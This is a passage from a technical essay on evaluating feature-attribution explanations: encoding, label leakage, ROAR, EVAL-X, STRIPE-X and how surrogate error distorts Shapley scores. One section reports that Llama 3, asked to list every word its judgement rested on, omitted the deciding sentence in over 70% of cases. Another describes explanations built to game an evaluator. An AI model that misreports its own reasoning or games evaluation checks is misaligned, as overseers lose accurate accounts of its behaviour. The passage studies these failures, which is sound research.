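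In ROAR's tests, many popular methods did no better than random scores, and Cai and colleagues trace much of this result to negative scores. ROAR removes features from the highest score down, so features with strongly negative scores stay in the data. A feature can have a negative score for one class because it is stronger evidence for another, and still be very informative. For example, suppose three classes each start with a probability of one third. If a feature adds 1 to the log-odds score for "kite" and 2 to the score for "bird", the probability of "kite" falls to 0.24, even though the feature raised its score.

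One experiment removed 90% of the features. Retraining on the 10% with the highest scores gave over 20% higher accuracy than retraining on the features ROAR left. Removing features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign, gave 6% lower accuracy than removing them at random. So the explanation method had found relevant features, but ROAR did not show this.

Cai and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the top features instead of removing them. This addresses negative scores but not encoding, which it may make worse. A model retrained on L2X's one-pixel images could learn the same code as L2X's predictor and make the explanations look excellent.

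They also suggest adjusting only the classifier's last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining on the kept features. It may also limit encoding somewhat, because the earlier layers never adapt to the masks, but those layers could still carry enough information about a gap's position for the last layer to use.

### Two definitions on one example

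The definition of encoding that Puli and colleagues give compares the label distribution before and after someone learns which features the selector chose. A selector encodes if, with non-zero probability, it returns an explanation for which

$$F(y \mid x_S, s) \neq F(y \mid x_S).$$

Encoding requires that the shown values leave some doubt about whether the selector would choose $S$, and that the choice add information about the label. A selector that always shows the same features can't encode, because its choice is never in doubt.

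In Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, the same inequality defines "label leakage". The paper adds a second kind, "feature leakage", which occurs when the choice reveals something about the hidden features:

$$F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S, s) \neq F(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S).$$

A selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values of the features in $S$, and not on the hidden features or the label.

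The three-bit example shows where the definitions differ if we add a fourth fair bit, $d$, unrelated to everything else. The table gives the probability that the label is 1 for an input whose four bits are all 1.

| What the selector shows | From the shown values | Once the choice is known | Encoding | Feature leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ if $c = 1$, otherwise $b$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes | yes |
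| $a$ if $d = 1$, otherwise $b$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | no | yes |
| $c$, plus $a$ if $c = 1$ or $b$ if $c = 0$ | 0.9 | 0.9 | no | no |
| always $c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | no | no |

The second selector reveals the value of $d$, which is useless for predicting the label. Puli and colleagues give a similar selector as an example of one that does not encode, but it violates the stricter condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues. An advantage of the stricter condition is that one can check it without knowing anything about the label. The weaker definition of Puli and colleagues seems better for judging whether an explanation misleads people about the label, since revealing an irrelevant coin toss does little harm.

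Oosterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter condition can also force the selector to choose without looking at the input. This happens when every combination of feature values can occur and the selector may show only one feature. If its choice depended on the input, its decision not to show a feature would reveal something about that feature.

Their method, SUWR, works within this limit by choosing features in steps. The first choice uses no feature values, each later choice depends only on values already shown, and the selector can't remove a feature once it has been chosen. In the example, it could show $c$ first and then $a$ or $b$, like the third selector in the table. On the first synthetic dataset with a branching feature, SUWR had an AUROC of 0.810 on new records, compared with 0.748 for REAL-X and 0.818 for a predictor that received exactly the relevant features. Oosterhuis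 and colleagues believe the other methods did worse because leakage gives them more ways to overfit.

### Separate training does not make a selector honest

Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested whether existing methods leak. They used ten fair bits and a label determined by them, so they could calculate almost exactly the highest accuracy a leak-free selector can reach with a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a network for tabular data that selects features as it predicts) all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage.

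REAL-X is included because its selector's choice can still depend on features it hides, even though its predictor never trains on the selector's masks and so can't learn a code from them. In the three-bit example, suppose a perfect surrogate scores the first selector, which shows $a$ or $b$ depending on $c$. The surrogate gives the observed label a probability of 0.7 in nine cases out of ten and 0.3 in the tenth, so the average log-likelihood is −0.44. A leak-free selector that shows one bit has to choose without looking at the bits, and the best it can do is −0.61. The first selector scores higher because it uses the hidden bit $c$ to find the bit worth showing.

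Puli and colleagues found the same behaviour in practice. They built images from four patches, with coloured squares on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal set the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, for every image in the dataset it selected the animal that set the label and hid the colour. In a simulation with five features, at least 80% of its selections followed the same pattern.

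This doesn't contradict REAL-X's perfect record with $x_{11}$, because there it could select any number of features, with a penalty for each. When only one feature can be selected, the deciding feature is a poor choice because its value alone does not help predict the label, even though it is essential for interpreting the others.

### Measuring what the choice adds

Puli and colleagues call an evaluation method a weak detector if it never gives its best possible score to an encoding explanation, and a strong detector if it scores every non-encoding explanation higher than every encoding one.

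With exact probabilities and log-likelihood as the score, EVAL-X is a weak detector. An explanation gets the best possible score only if $F(y \mid x_S) = F(y \mid x)$, in which case the choice of features adds no information about the label. But a short explanation usually can't reach that score, and below it EVAL-X can rank explanations wrongly. In the example, the encoding selector scores −0.44, higher than the selector that follows $d$ (−0.61) and the one that always shows $c$ (−0.69). If only one bit is allowed, no selector scores higher than the encoding one. ROAR isn't even a weak detector, because it gives the encoding selector a perfect score.

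To get a strong detector, they subtract a penalty from the EVAL-X score. Let $E_S$ be 1 if the selector chooses $S$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty uses the mutual information between $E_S$ and the label, which is the average reduction in the label's entropy when someone learns $E_S$:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x_S)\bigr] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[I(E_S; y \mid x_S)\bigr].$$

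A non-encoding explanation has zero mutual information, so its score is never below minus the entropy of the label, which is −0.69 for a label that is 1 half the time. The encoding selector in the example has mutual information of 0.102. With $\alpha = 20$, the value chosen in the paper, its score falls from −0.44 to −2.48, well below that threshold. An explanation that encodes only slightly can still score above the threshold. If its EVAL-X score were −0.44, its mutual information would have to be less than about 0.013.

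The method requires estimating more models than EVAL-X does. The first term requires a surrogate. The second also requires a classifier that predicts whether the selector will choose $S$, once from the shown values alone and once from the shown values and the label. This classifier must be retrained for each explanation method. One can instead use a generative model to produce complete inputs that match the shown values and label, then run the selector on them, but generating complete inputs is also difficult.

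Errors in the penalty are also multiplied by 20. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the best explanation showed both the colour and the right animal, so its penalty should have been zero. Its score still dropped from −0.34 to −0.38, which corresponds to an error of 0.002 in the mutual information. The error was harmless here because the encoding explanation's score dropped much further, from −0.41 to −0.87, but an error ten times as large would have made the two explanations hard to tell apart.

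A faulty surrogate can even lead EVAL-X to give noise a perfect score. In an example from Puli and colleagues, the label is 1 when two bits differ, and two other features are pure noise. The surrogate wrongly predicts 1 with certainty when only the first noise feature is visible, and 0 when only the second is. A selector that knows the label can then get a perfect score by showing the first noise feature for every 1 and the second for every 0. The penalty would still apply to this selector if the additional classifier worked properly, because the choice of feature completely determines the label.

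### Explanations written by a language model

Puli and colleagues used STRIPE-X to test whether a language model encodes when it explains itself. They wrote short film reviews from a template in which one adjective describes the reviewer's day and another describes the film. Some reviews end with "that is it" and others with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge the sentiment and list the words that mattered, and told it to include every word it had based the selection on.

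For a review that described the day as resplendent and the film as hollow, the model listed only "hollow". When the ending swapped the adjectives, it listed only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the data, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which one did. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

This is clear evidence that words outside the list also affected it. The evidence comes from one model, one prompt and artificial reviews in which a single sentence can reverse the meaning, so the rate could be very different for ordinary text or newer models. The failure is easy to confirm without STRIPE-X, because changing only the ending changes which adjective the model lists.

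### Encoded explanations that score well

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, challenged EVAL-X by building encoded explanations that score well on it. They treat an explanation as encoded if the only information it uses from the classifier is the predicted label. They count the encoding as detected if EVAL-X's accuracy on the explanations falls more than 10% below the classifier's accuracy.

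The first method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative film reviews. It then explains a prediction by showing the words in the review most typical of the predicted label. The classifier was right for 92.5% of reviews. Given only the words shown, EVAL-X was right for 61.5% of reviews with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. So EVAL-X detected that the choice of words carried the label in very short explanations, but not in those of ten words or more.

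The second method exploits EVAL-X itself. Anyone with access to it can try each word in a review and show one for which EVAL-X returns the desired label. Its accuracy on these one-word explanations matches the classifier's. Someone without access can train imitations on the same data, since the training procedure is public. Hsia and colleagues trained four and let them vote on which word to show. EVAL-X predicted the correct label from that single word for 84% of the reviews.

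Puli and colleagues reply with the distinction between weak and strong detection. An encoded explanation can score well, but it can't achieve the best possible log-likelihood if the surrogate's probabilities are exact. This is compatible with the results of Hsia and colleagues, who measured accuracy and AUROC. If a word raises the probability of the right label from 0.50 to 0.51, the prediction counts as fully correct in the accuracy score, while the log-likelihood only improves from −0.69 to −0.67. Reporting log-likelihood would weaken the second attack when that attack relies on words with such small effects.

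Log-likelihood helps less against the first attack, because words typical of positive reviews do predict a positive review. Given the review "my day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector might use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then show "terrible", which describes the day but is a stronger sign of a negative review in general. EVAL-X correctly treats "terrible" as evidence, even though the selector relied on "not great".

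STRIPE-X is designed to detect this as well. Puli and colleagues built a selector of this kind for the images of cats and dogs. It scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, higher than the −0.61 for always showing the same patch, and STRIPE-X's penalty lowered its score to −1.30. However, that selector wasn't trained to evade the penalty. The penalty uses a classifier that is also a trained model others can imitate, so a selector could learn to exploit its mistakes, just as it could exploit EVAL-X's.

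## Telling label leakage from surrogate error

L2X, INVASE and REAL-X choose features from the input alone, though their choice can encode a prediction. Many attribution methods also need a class, because their scores measure each feature's effect on the probability of one particular label. An analyst studying past patients might use such a method to explain the diagnosis in each patient's file. The explanation then depends on the true label, and Jethani and colleagues (2023) show that it can predict the label better than the patient's complete record does. They call this label leakage. A surrogate that predicts poorly from complete records can also make explanations appear more predictive than the records, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused the result.

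### Inclusion curves and iAUC

An inclusion curve plots how well the surrogate predicts the true label as it receives more of the top-scored features. Let $e(x, y)$ be the attribution scores for an input, and let $S_n$ be the $n$ percent of features with the highest scores, rounded up to a whole number of features. With $q$ for the surrogate, the height of the curve is the average log-likelihood

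$$C_q(n) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim F}\bigl[\log q(y \mid x_{S_n})\bigr],$$

and the iAUC is the average of $C_q(n)$ over all $n$ from 0 to 100. A higher iAUC is better. In their experiments, Jethani and colleagues measure the curve at 13 values of $n$, which are closer together near the two ends, and join the points with straight lines to approximate the area.

All methods have the same value at $n = 100$, because the scores don't matter once every feature is shown. A horizontal line at that height, the full-input line, makes leakage visible, because a curve rises above it wherever partial inputs predicted the labels better than complete ones.

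The flu example from the first section has only two symptoms, so its curves are easy to compute exactly. Any $n$ up to 50 shows one symptom and any larger $n$ shows both, so the iAUC is the average of those two scores.

| How the first symptom is chosen | None shown | One shown | Both shown | iAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fever | −0.692 | −0.438 | −0.390 | −0.414 |
| Always cough | −0.692 | −0.499 | −0.390 | −0.445 |
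| Highest Shapley value for the true label | −0.692 | −0.293 | −0.390 | −0.342 |

With the true label, showing one symptom scores higher than showing both. Among patients with a fever but no cough, half have flu. For those with flu, the fever has a positive Shapley value and the missing cough a negative one, so the explanation shows only the fever, which on its own gives flu a probability of 0.82. For those without flu, the Shapley values have the opposite signs, so the explanation shows only the missing cough, which gives "no flu" a probability of 0.82. Each patient appears to be a fairly clear case, although the complete record gives even odds.

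A high iAUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked features are the best set of every size. Jethani and colleagues give an example with three features. Together, $x_1$ and $x_2$ predict the label perfectly, but each predicts it poorly alone, while $x_3$ alone is almost perfect. The best single feature is therefore $x_3$, and the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$. No ranking can provide both, because a ranking that starts with $x_3$ also includes it in the top two.

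### Three lemmas about leakage

The first lemma in the 2023 paper states that a method using the true label can beat the complete input. For some class-dependent method, some data distribution and some $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x_{S_n})\bigr] > \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

The proof is an example in which $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $x_2$ always equals 1/2, and the label is 1 with probability $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The method shows $x_1$ if $x_1$ supports the true label, and $x_2$ otherwise. Since $x_2$ never varies, seeing it leaves both labels at a probability of 1/2. Suppose $x_1 = 0.9$, so label 1 has a probability of 0.7. If the true label is 1, the method shows $x_1$ and the probability of that label stays at 0.7, but if the true label is 0, the method shows $x_2$, which raises the probability of that label from 0.3 to 0.5.

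Let $p$ be the probability of the likelier label, which is uniform between 1/2 and 3/4. The average log-likelihood with both features is

$$4\int_{1/2}^{3/4} \bigl[p \log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\bigr]\,dp \approx -0.650,$$

and with the one feature chosen by the method it is

$$4\int_{1/2}^{3/4} \bigl[p \log p + (1-p)\log\tfrac{1}{2}\bigr]\,dp \approx -0.549.$$

The whole gain comes from the 37.5% of inputs whose label was the less likely one. For these inputs, the method hides the evidence against the label. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with a discharge note that contains the words "pt denies chest pain". Given the complete note, the chance of readmission might be 55%, but without the word "denies" it could look like 80%.

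This example was built to prove a point, but leakage also occurs with ordinary methods. In the flu table, ordinary Shapley values computed from exact probabilities exceed the full-input line by 0.098. The leak occurs only when each record's label determines which class is explained. If an analyst explains the same class for every record, such as flu for all patients, the scores depend only on the input.

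The second lemma covers methods that never use the true label. Their average log-likelihood can't exceed that of the complete input. For a fixed input $x$, such a method always shows the same subset $S$ and the labels follow $F(y \mid x)$, so for any distribution $r$ over the labels

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(y \mid x)}\bigl[\log r(y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim F(y \mid x)}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x)\bigr] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,r\bigr).$$

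The divergence is never negative (Gibbs' inequality), so setting $r = F(y \mid x_S)$ and averaging over inputs proves the lemma.

Jethani and colleagues prove it differently, from the fact that processing an input can't add information about the label. The proof by Gibbs' inequality has the advantage that $r$ can be any distribution, including the output of a bad surrogate. It also shows that the shortfall is exactly the average divergence from $F(y \mid x)$ to $F(y \mid x_S)$, a result Puli and colleagues derive as well. If the surrogate is perfect, the method with the smallest such divergence, averaged over $n$, therefore has the best iAUC without the label. Distribution-aware methods are designed to keep a divergence of this kind small.

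The second lemma also covers methods that explain the predicted class, because the prediction is a function of the input. But the third lemma shows that these methods can mislead someone about an individual case. In its example, $x_1$ is 1 with probability 0.8, $x_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5, and there are three classes. Class 1 has probability 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and probability 0.5 otherwise. The other two classes split the remaining probability equally, so the prediction is always class 1. The method shows $x_1$ when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ when $x_1 = 0$.

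| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Share of inputs | Probability of class 1 given both | Feature shown | Probability of class 1 given that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | $x_1$ | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 1.0 | $x_1$ | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0.5 | $x_2$ | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0.5 | $x_2$ | 0.9 |

For half of the inputs, the predicted class looks more likely than it is. This doesn't inflate the inclusion curve, because overconfidence lowers the log-likelihood whenever the label is another class. The average log-likelihood falls from −0.624 with both features to −0.848 with one.

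Choosing the feature with the smaller KL divergence would avoid the problem here, since that choice never puts class 1 above its full-input probability, but distribution-aware methods can still have the problem in other cases. Suppose a patient with a cough but no fever has a 0.7 probability of not having flu. The missing fever is the better one-symptom explanation by KL divergence, yet it raises that probability to 0.86. Because $F(y \mid x_S)$ is an average over all the ways to complete the input, it must exceed the full-input probability for some of them unless they all give the same probability. Any short explanation carries this risk, and a method that looks for features supporting the predicted class increases it.

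### What an imperfect surrogate changes

The lemmas compare exact probabilities, but a measured curve and its full-input line are both computed with the surrogate. Let $L = \mathbb{E}[\log F(y \mid x)]$ be the score of a perfect predictor on complete inputs, and let $\Delta$ be the surrogate's full-input error. The line then appears at $L - \Delta$ instead of $L$.

If a method doesn't use the true label, Gibbs' inequality with $r = q(y \mid x_S)$ gives

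$$C_q(n) - (L - \Delta) = \Delta - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(F(y \mid x)\,\|\,q(y \mid x_S)\bigr)\Bigr] \le \Delta.$$

Its curve can therefore rise above the line by at most the full-input error. If we observe an excess of 0.02, then $\Delta$ is at least 0.02.

If the method does use the true label, the subset depends on $y$ and the inequality no longer applies. Adding and subtracting the exact probabilities splits the excess into three terms:

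$$C_q(n) - (L - \Delta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x_S) - \log F(y \mid x)\bigr]}_{\text{true leakage}} + \Delta - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log F(y \mid x_S) - \log q(y \mid x_S)\bigr]}_{\text{error on the selected subsets}}.$$

Suppose the surrogate for the flu example is exact when it sees one symptom but doubles the log-odds when it sees both, like the overconfident surrogate for the two bits. Its full-input error is 0.108, which lowers the line from −0.390 to −0.498. The one-symptom scores don't change:

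| Method | Score with one symptom | Excess over the exact line | Excess over the surrogate's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-KL | −0.438 | −0.048 | 0.060 |
| SHAP-S with the true label | −0.293 | 0.098 | 0.206 |

SHAP-KL now appears to outperform the complete record, although it never used a label. The excess for SHAP-S has doubled, and slightly more than half of that excess comes from the surrogate's error.

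### Selecting the surrogate's overestimates

The last term in the decomposition, the error on the selected subsets, can reduce or increase the excess. Errors normally lower a log-likelihood, which would reduce the excess. But a method that selects subsets for a high probability of the true label tends to pick ones where the surrogate overestimates that probability, which can make the term negative and increase the excess.

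Suppose two subsets both give the true label a probability of 0.6, and the surrogate's estimates are off by +0.05 or −0.05, independently and with equal chance. The larger estimate is 0.65 if at least one error is positive, which has probability 3/4, and 0.55 otherwise. It averages 0.625, which is 0.025 too high. With ten such subsets, the largest estimate would almost always be 0.65. In practice, similar subsets probably have similar errors, which weakens this upward bias, and if the errors were always equal, the bias would disappear.

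The effect can produce an excess without any true leakage. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.6 and neither of two features has anything to do with it. The surrogate correctly returns 0.6 for the complete input, but it returns 0.65 when only the first feature is visible and 0.55 when only the second is. A method with access to the label shows the first feature when the label is 1 and the second when it is 0. The average log-likelihood is

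$$0.6 \log 0.65 + 0.4 \log 0.45 \approx -0.578,$$

compared with −0.673 for the complete input. The excess is 0.095, about the same as in the flu example with exact probabilities. Yet the true leakage is zero, since the exact probability is 0.6 whatever the method shows, and the full-input error is zero as well. This excess requires both a faulty surrogate and access to the label. Without the label, the method could not match its choice to the outcome, and always showing the first feature would score −0.678.

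The effect should be strongest when the explanation method and the evaluation use the same surrogate. This appears to be the case for SHAP-S and FastSHAP in the 2023 paper, where the model that supplies their value function has the same objective and parameters as the model that evaluates them. The other five class-dependent methods in that paper compute their scores from the original model, so the surrogate's overestimates can't affect those scores directly. But the two models were trained on the same records and may share some mistakes.

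### The true-label experiments

Jethani and colleagues tested seven class-dependent methods: LIME, SHAP, SHAP-S, FastSHAP and three that use the model's gradients (Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad). They used each method to explain the true label of every test record, then drew each method's inclusion curve. Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks, so they did not use it on text.

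The first task was to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, in a collection of 21,430 electrocardiograms. The condition was present in 7.75% of them. The second task was to grade diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and the third was to predict from a hospital discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. On all three datasets, many of the class-dependent curves rose above the full-input line.

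They then compared SHAP-S and FastSHAP with SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL, which use the same calculations but never use the label. The curves of the two KL methods generally stayed below the line. The slight exceptions were FastSHAP-KL on the retinal photographs and SHAP-KL on the discharge notes.

An additional test compared just SHAP-S and SHAP-KL on 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Only SHAP-S rose above the line.

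### The inference that leakage is the main cause

Jethani and colleagues acknowledge that an excess could come from leakage or from the surrogate's error. They argue that leakage is the primary cause, in roughly these steps:

1. A distribution-aware method can't do better than the complete input.
2. If the curve of SHAP-KL or FastSHAP-KL rises above the line, the surrogate must be wrong, and the height of the rise indicates how wrong.
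3. The class-dependent methods rise higher than that.
4. Leakage is therefore the main reason for their excess.

The opening premise is correct for test records from the distribution that the surrogate learned. The balanced retinal test images come from a different distribution, and with such a sample, a label-blind method can show an excess even if the surrogate is perfect.

Suppose 10% of people have an illness, and a test is positive for 60% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A rule shows positive results and hides negative ones. With exact probabilities and a representative sample, this rule scores −0.278, below the −0.262 for always showing the result. With the same probabilities but a sample that is half ill and half healthy, the rule scores −0.808, above the −0.933 for always showing the result. Hiding negative results lowers the predicted probability that people are healthy, which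 improves the score when illness is five times as common in the sample as the model's probabilities imply.

Puli and colleagues, one of whom worked on the retinal experiment, cite it in their 2024 paper as a case where misestimation made partial inputs score higher than complete ones. That may be right, but the balanced test images could have produced the same result even if the surrogate had learned without error. The discharge notes don't have this problem, because Jethani and colleagues balanced the classes before dividing the notes into training and test sets. Chance could still explain part of the partial notes' slight advantage over complete ones. If the difference in log-likelihood between a partial and a complete note has a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 584 notes has a standard error of about 0.008.

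The weakest step is treating the height of the KL methods' curves as a measure of the surrogate's error. By the inequality above, their excess is the full-input error minus the loss from using partial inputs, so it is only a lower bound on the full-input error. In the flu example with the overconfident surrogate, SHAP-KL has an excess of 0.060, while the full-input error is 0.108. SHAP-S has an excess of 0.206, of which leakage accounts for 0.098 and the full-input error for 0.108. Because this excess is more than three times that of SHAP-KL, the argument would wrongly identify leakage as the main cause.

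SHAP-KL is also poorly suited to revealing full-input error because it favours subsets that reproduce the surrogate's full-input output, even when that output is wrong. Suppose a label has a true probability of 0.7 given the complete input, but the surrogate returns 0.9. One subset also yields 0.9 and another yields 0.7. SHAP-KL selects the subset that yields 0.9, so its score equals the full-input score and the excess is zero. The other subset would give an excess of 0.154, which is the full-input error. A curve that stays on or below the line, like SHAP-KL's on CIFAR-10, therefore doesn't show that the surrogate is accurate on complete inputs.

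The comparison also does not capture the error from selected overestimates. This error arises only when the choice depends on the true label, so no experiment with a label-blind method can measure it.

The surrogate's own loss can't distinguish label leakage from surrogate error either. Its loss on complete inputs is an upper bound on the full-input error. Log-likelihoods never exceed zero, so that loss is also the most a curve can rise above the line. The bound is always at least as large as the excess, so it can never rule out that the full-input error explains all of it.

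The full-input error may not be small, even if the surrogate was trained carefully. Oosterhuis and colleagues compared predictors on synthetic data with eleven features and 10,000 training records. In one dataset only the first two features affect the label, so choosing to show just those two reveals nothing about the individual record. A predictor trained on all eleven features had an AUROC of 0.578, while one trained on the two relevant features had 0.700. On two similar datasets the scores were 0.789 against 0.895 and 0.854 against 0.903. With exact probabilities there would be no difference, since the other features are noise. The gap shows that estimation error alone can make partial inputs look much better than complete ones, although the comparison used separately trained predictors rather than one surrogate, and AUROC rather than log-likelihood.

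Jethani and colleagues' conclusion is still plausible. The true leakage is probably well above zero, because even exact Shapley values leak whenever a record contains evidence both for and against its label, as most medical records do. Surrogate error also seems unlikely to explain most of the excess, since the excess appears on four very different datasets and the label-blind curves hardly rise above the line on any of them. But the experiments don't establish what share of the excess is leakage.

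### What would settle the question

Some checks need no knowledge of the true probabilities. One is to use validation records to recalibrate the surrogate's outputs on complete inputs, then redraw the line. Puli and colleagues suggest calibration as a general remedy for misestimated evaluation models. In the flu example, halving the log-odds for complete records would remove the full-input error. A real surrogate would also have errors that recalibration can't fix, so the line would probably still be somewhat too low.

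Another check is to train a second surrogate on separate records and use it only for evaluation. If the first surrogate overestimates a subset, the second is then not especially likely to overestimate it too, unless both make the same kind of mistake.

A third is to have SHAP-S explain a random label, drawn for each record from the model's probabilities, instead of the true one. The method and the surrogate stay the same, but the choice of features no longer depends on the true label. In the flu example, this lowers the one-symptom score from −0.293 to −0.453. The difference of 0.160 is the benefit of having the label, and the full-input error can't affect it because the comparison doesn't involve the line. This would show clearly whether using the true label inflates an evaluation, but not whether the explanation beats a perfect predictor with the complete input, which is how Jethani and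 colleagues define leakage.

Answering that requires knowing the true probabilities. Oosterhuis and colleagues knew them in their test with ten fair bits. They multiplied the bits in five pairs, added the products and squared the sum to get the value to be predicted. TabNet predicted this value perfectly from two of the ten bits. Estimation error could not explain that result, because all the methods received the complete distribution of 1,024 inputs. The selectors in this test used only the input, but the same design would work for attribution scores computed from the true label.

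Puli and colleagues also worked with known distributions, mostly with independent features. For any visible subset, they estimated the true probability of the label by redrawing the hidden features 500 times and averaging. A researcher could train a surrogate on such data, run SHAP-S with the true label and calculate the three terms in the excess separately. They didn't do this, and they left explanations that use the observed label to future work.

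A small simulation would show which term can dominate, but not which one did for photographs divided into 289 blocks. A more informative experiment would keep the real photographs and replace their labels. The experimenter would train a classifier on the original labels, then draw a new label for each photograph from the classifier's probabilities. The classifier's output would then be the true label distribution, so the correct height of the full-input line would be known. Puli and colleagues recommend this distribution when the aim is to explain a model rather than the data. The experimenter could then train a new surrogate on the new labels and calculate its full-input error directly. Subtracting that error from the excess of SHAP-S would leave the true leakage and the selected overestimates, which a second surrogate could help separate. Training the surrogates would take most of the computation.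 The result would apply only approximately to the original labels, since a classifier's probabilities may be easier for a similar network to learn than the real relationship between photographs and disease.

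## How surrogate error enters attribution scores

An inclusion curve uses the surrogate only to evaluate existing explanations. SHAP-S, FastSHAP and their KL versions also use it to compute the attribution scores, because it provides the value of every subset in the Shapley formula. The effect of its errors on the scores depends on which subsets it gets wrong and in which direction, so its average accuracy only partly indicates how far off the scores will be.

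### The error of a single score

Take one input and write the surrogate's value for a subset as $\hat v(S) = v(S) + \varepsilon(S)$, where $v(S)$ is the correct value and $\varepsilon(S)$ is the error. The Shapley formula is linear in the values, so subtracting the correct score from the estimated one gives

$$\hat\phi_i - \phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl[ \varepsilon(S \cup \{i\}) - \varepsilon(S) \bigr].$$

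Adding a feature to a subset can change the surrogate's error. The weights add up to 1, so the error of the feature's score is the weighted average of these changes over all subsets without the feature.

In the example with two independent bits, an input of two ones has the values 0.6 with nothing shown, 0.7 with either bit and 0.9 with both, so each bit scores 0.15. Suppose the surrogate returns 0.8 instead of 0.7 when it sees only $x_1$. The scores become

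$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.8 - 0.6) + (0.9 - 0.7)\bigr] = 0.20, \qquad \hat\phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(0.7 - 0.6) + (0.9 - 0.8)\bigr] = 0.10.$$

A single error of 0.1 makes one bit look twice as important as the other. The error lowers the score of $x_2$ even though the surrogate is right about $x_2$ alone, because revealing $x_2$ after the other bit now seems to add less.

The two scores still add up to 0.30. In general, the errors in the scores add up to $\varepsilon$ for the complete input minus $\varepsilon$ for the empty one, so the total depends on only two of the $2^d$ subsets. Analysts often check that scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, but this check can't detect an error on any other subset. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, take the complete-input value from the original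 model and estimate the empty one by the average response in the training data, so their totals are about right however poor the regression is for the other subsets.

A constant error doesn't affect the scores. If the surrogate is 0.05 too high on every subset, the error cancels in each difference in the formula. If the error depends only on the number of features in the subset, and equals $g(k)$ for $k$ features, every score is off by the same amount, $(g(d) - g(0))/d$. A surrogate that gets steadily worse as features are added can therefore give incorrect scores but still rank the features correctly.

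An attribution score can be off by at most twice the surrogate's largest error on any subset. To reach that limit, the surrogate would have to be too high by that largest error on every subset with the feature and too low by the same amount on every subset without it.

The effect of an error also depends heavily on the subset where it occurs. With ten features, an error on the subset that shows only feature 1 adds a tenth of its size to that feature's score and subtracts a ninetieth from each of the other nine. An error on a single subset of five features changes each score by only 1/1,260 of its size. Individually, the subsets that show or hide just one feature matter most, and fair-coin masks rarely produce them when there are many features.

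If the surrogate's errors on all 1,024 subsets were independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error of a score would have a standard deviation of only 0.011. But suppose the surrogate has failed to learn how to use one feature, so its values are 0.05 too low wherever that feature is visible and 0.05 too high wherever it is hidden. The feature's score is then 0.10 too low, even though the typical error per subset is still 0.05. Since one network produces all the values, similar subsets probably have similar errors, so the independent case is too optimistic for real surrogates.

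### When the order of the features changes

People often read only the ranking of the features. The gap between two scores is also a weighted average, this time over the subsets that contain neither feature:

$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni i,j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!} \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \bigr].$$

Replacing $v$ with $\varepsilon$ gives the error in the gap. Two features switch order when this error is larger in magnitude than the true gap and has the opposite sign. That can't happen if the true gap is more than twice the surrogate's largest error. Errors on subsets that contain both features, or neither, don't affect their order.

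With two features, the gap between their scores equals the difference between the two one-feature values. For the flu patient with both symptoms, these values are 0.82 for the fever and 0.78 for the cough, and the scores are 0.23 and 0.19. Errors of 0.03 and 0.02, which would be small for most other purposes, are enough to reverse the order. If the surrogate returns 0.79 for the fever and 0.80 for the cough, the scores become 0.205 and 0.215.

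Rankings become less reliable as the number of features grows. The scores for one class of a retinal photograph add up to at most 1, so over 289 blocks they average at most 0.0035. If the surrogate has errors of up to 0.02, the order of two blocks is guaranteed only when their scores differ by more than 0.04. This threshold is conservative because errors partly cancel, but there is still little reason to trust the order of two blocks with nearly equal scores.

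### The KL value function

SHAP-KL values a subset by how close the surrogate's prediction from it is to the surrogate's full-input prediction, so the surrogate supplies both distributions. When Jethani and colleagues write out the resulting Shapley value, they describe it as the average gain in the label's log-probability when the feature is added, and they put the true distribution $F$ in both places. With the surrogate's own outputs, the score is instead

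$$\hat\phi_i = \sum_y p_{\text{surr}}(y \mid x)\,\hat\phi_i^{\log}(y),$$

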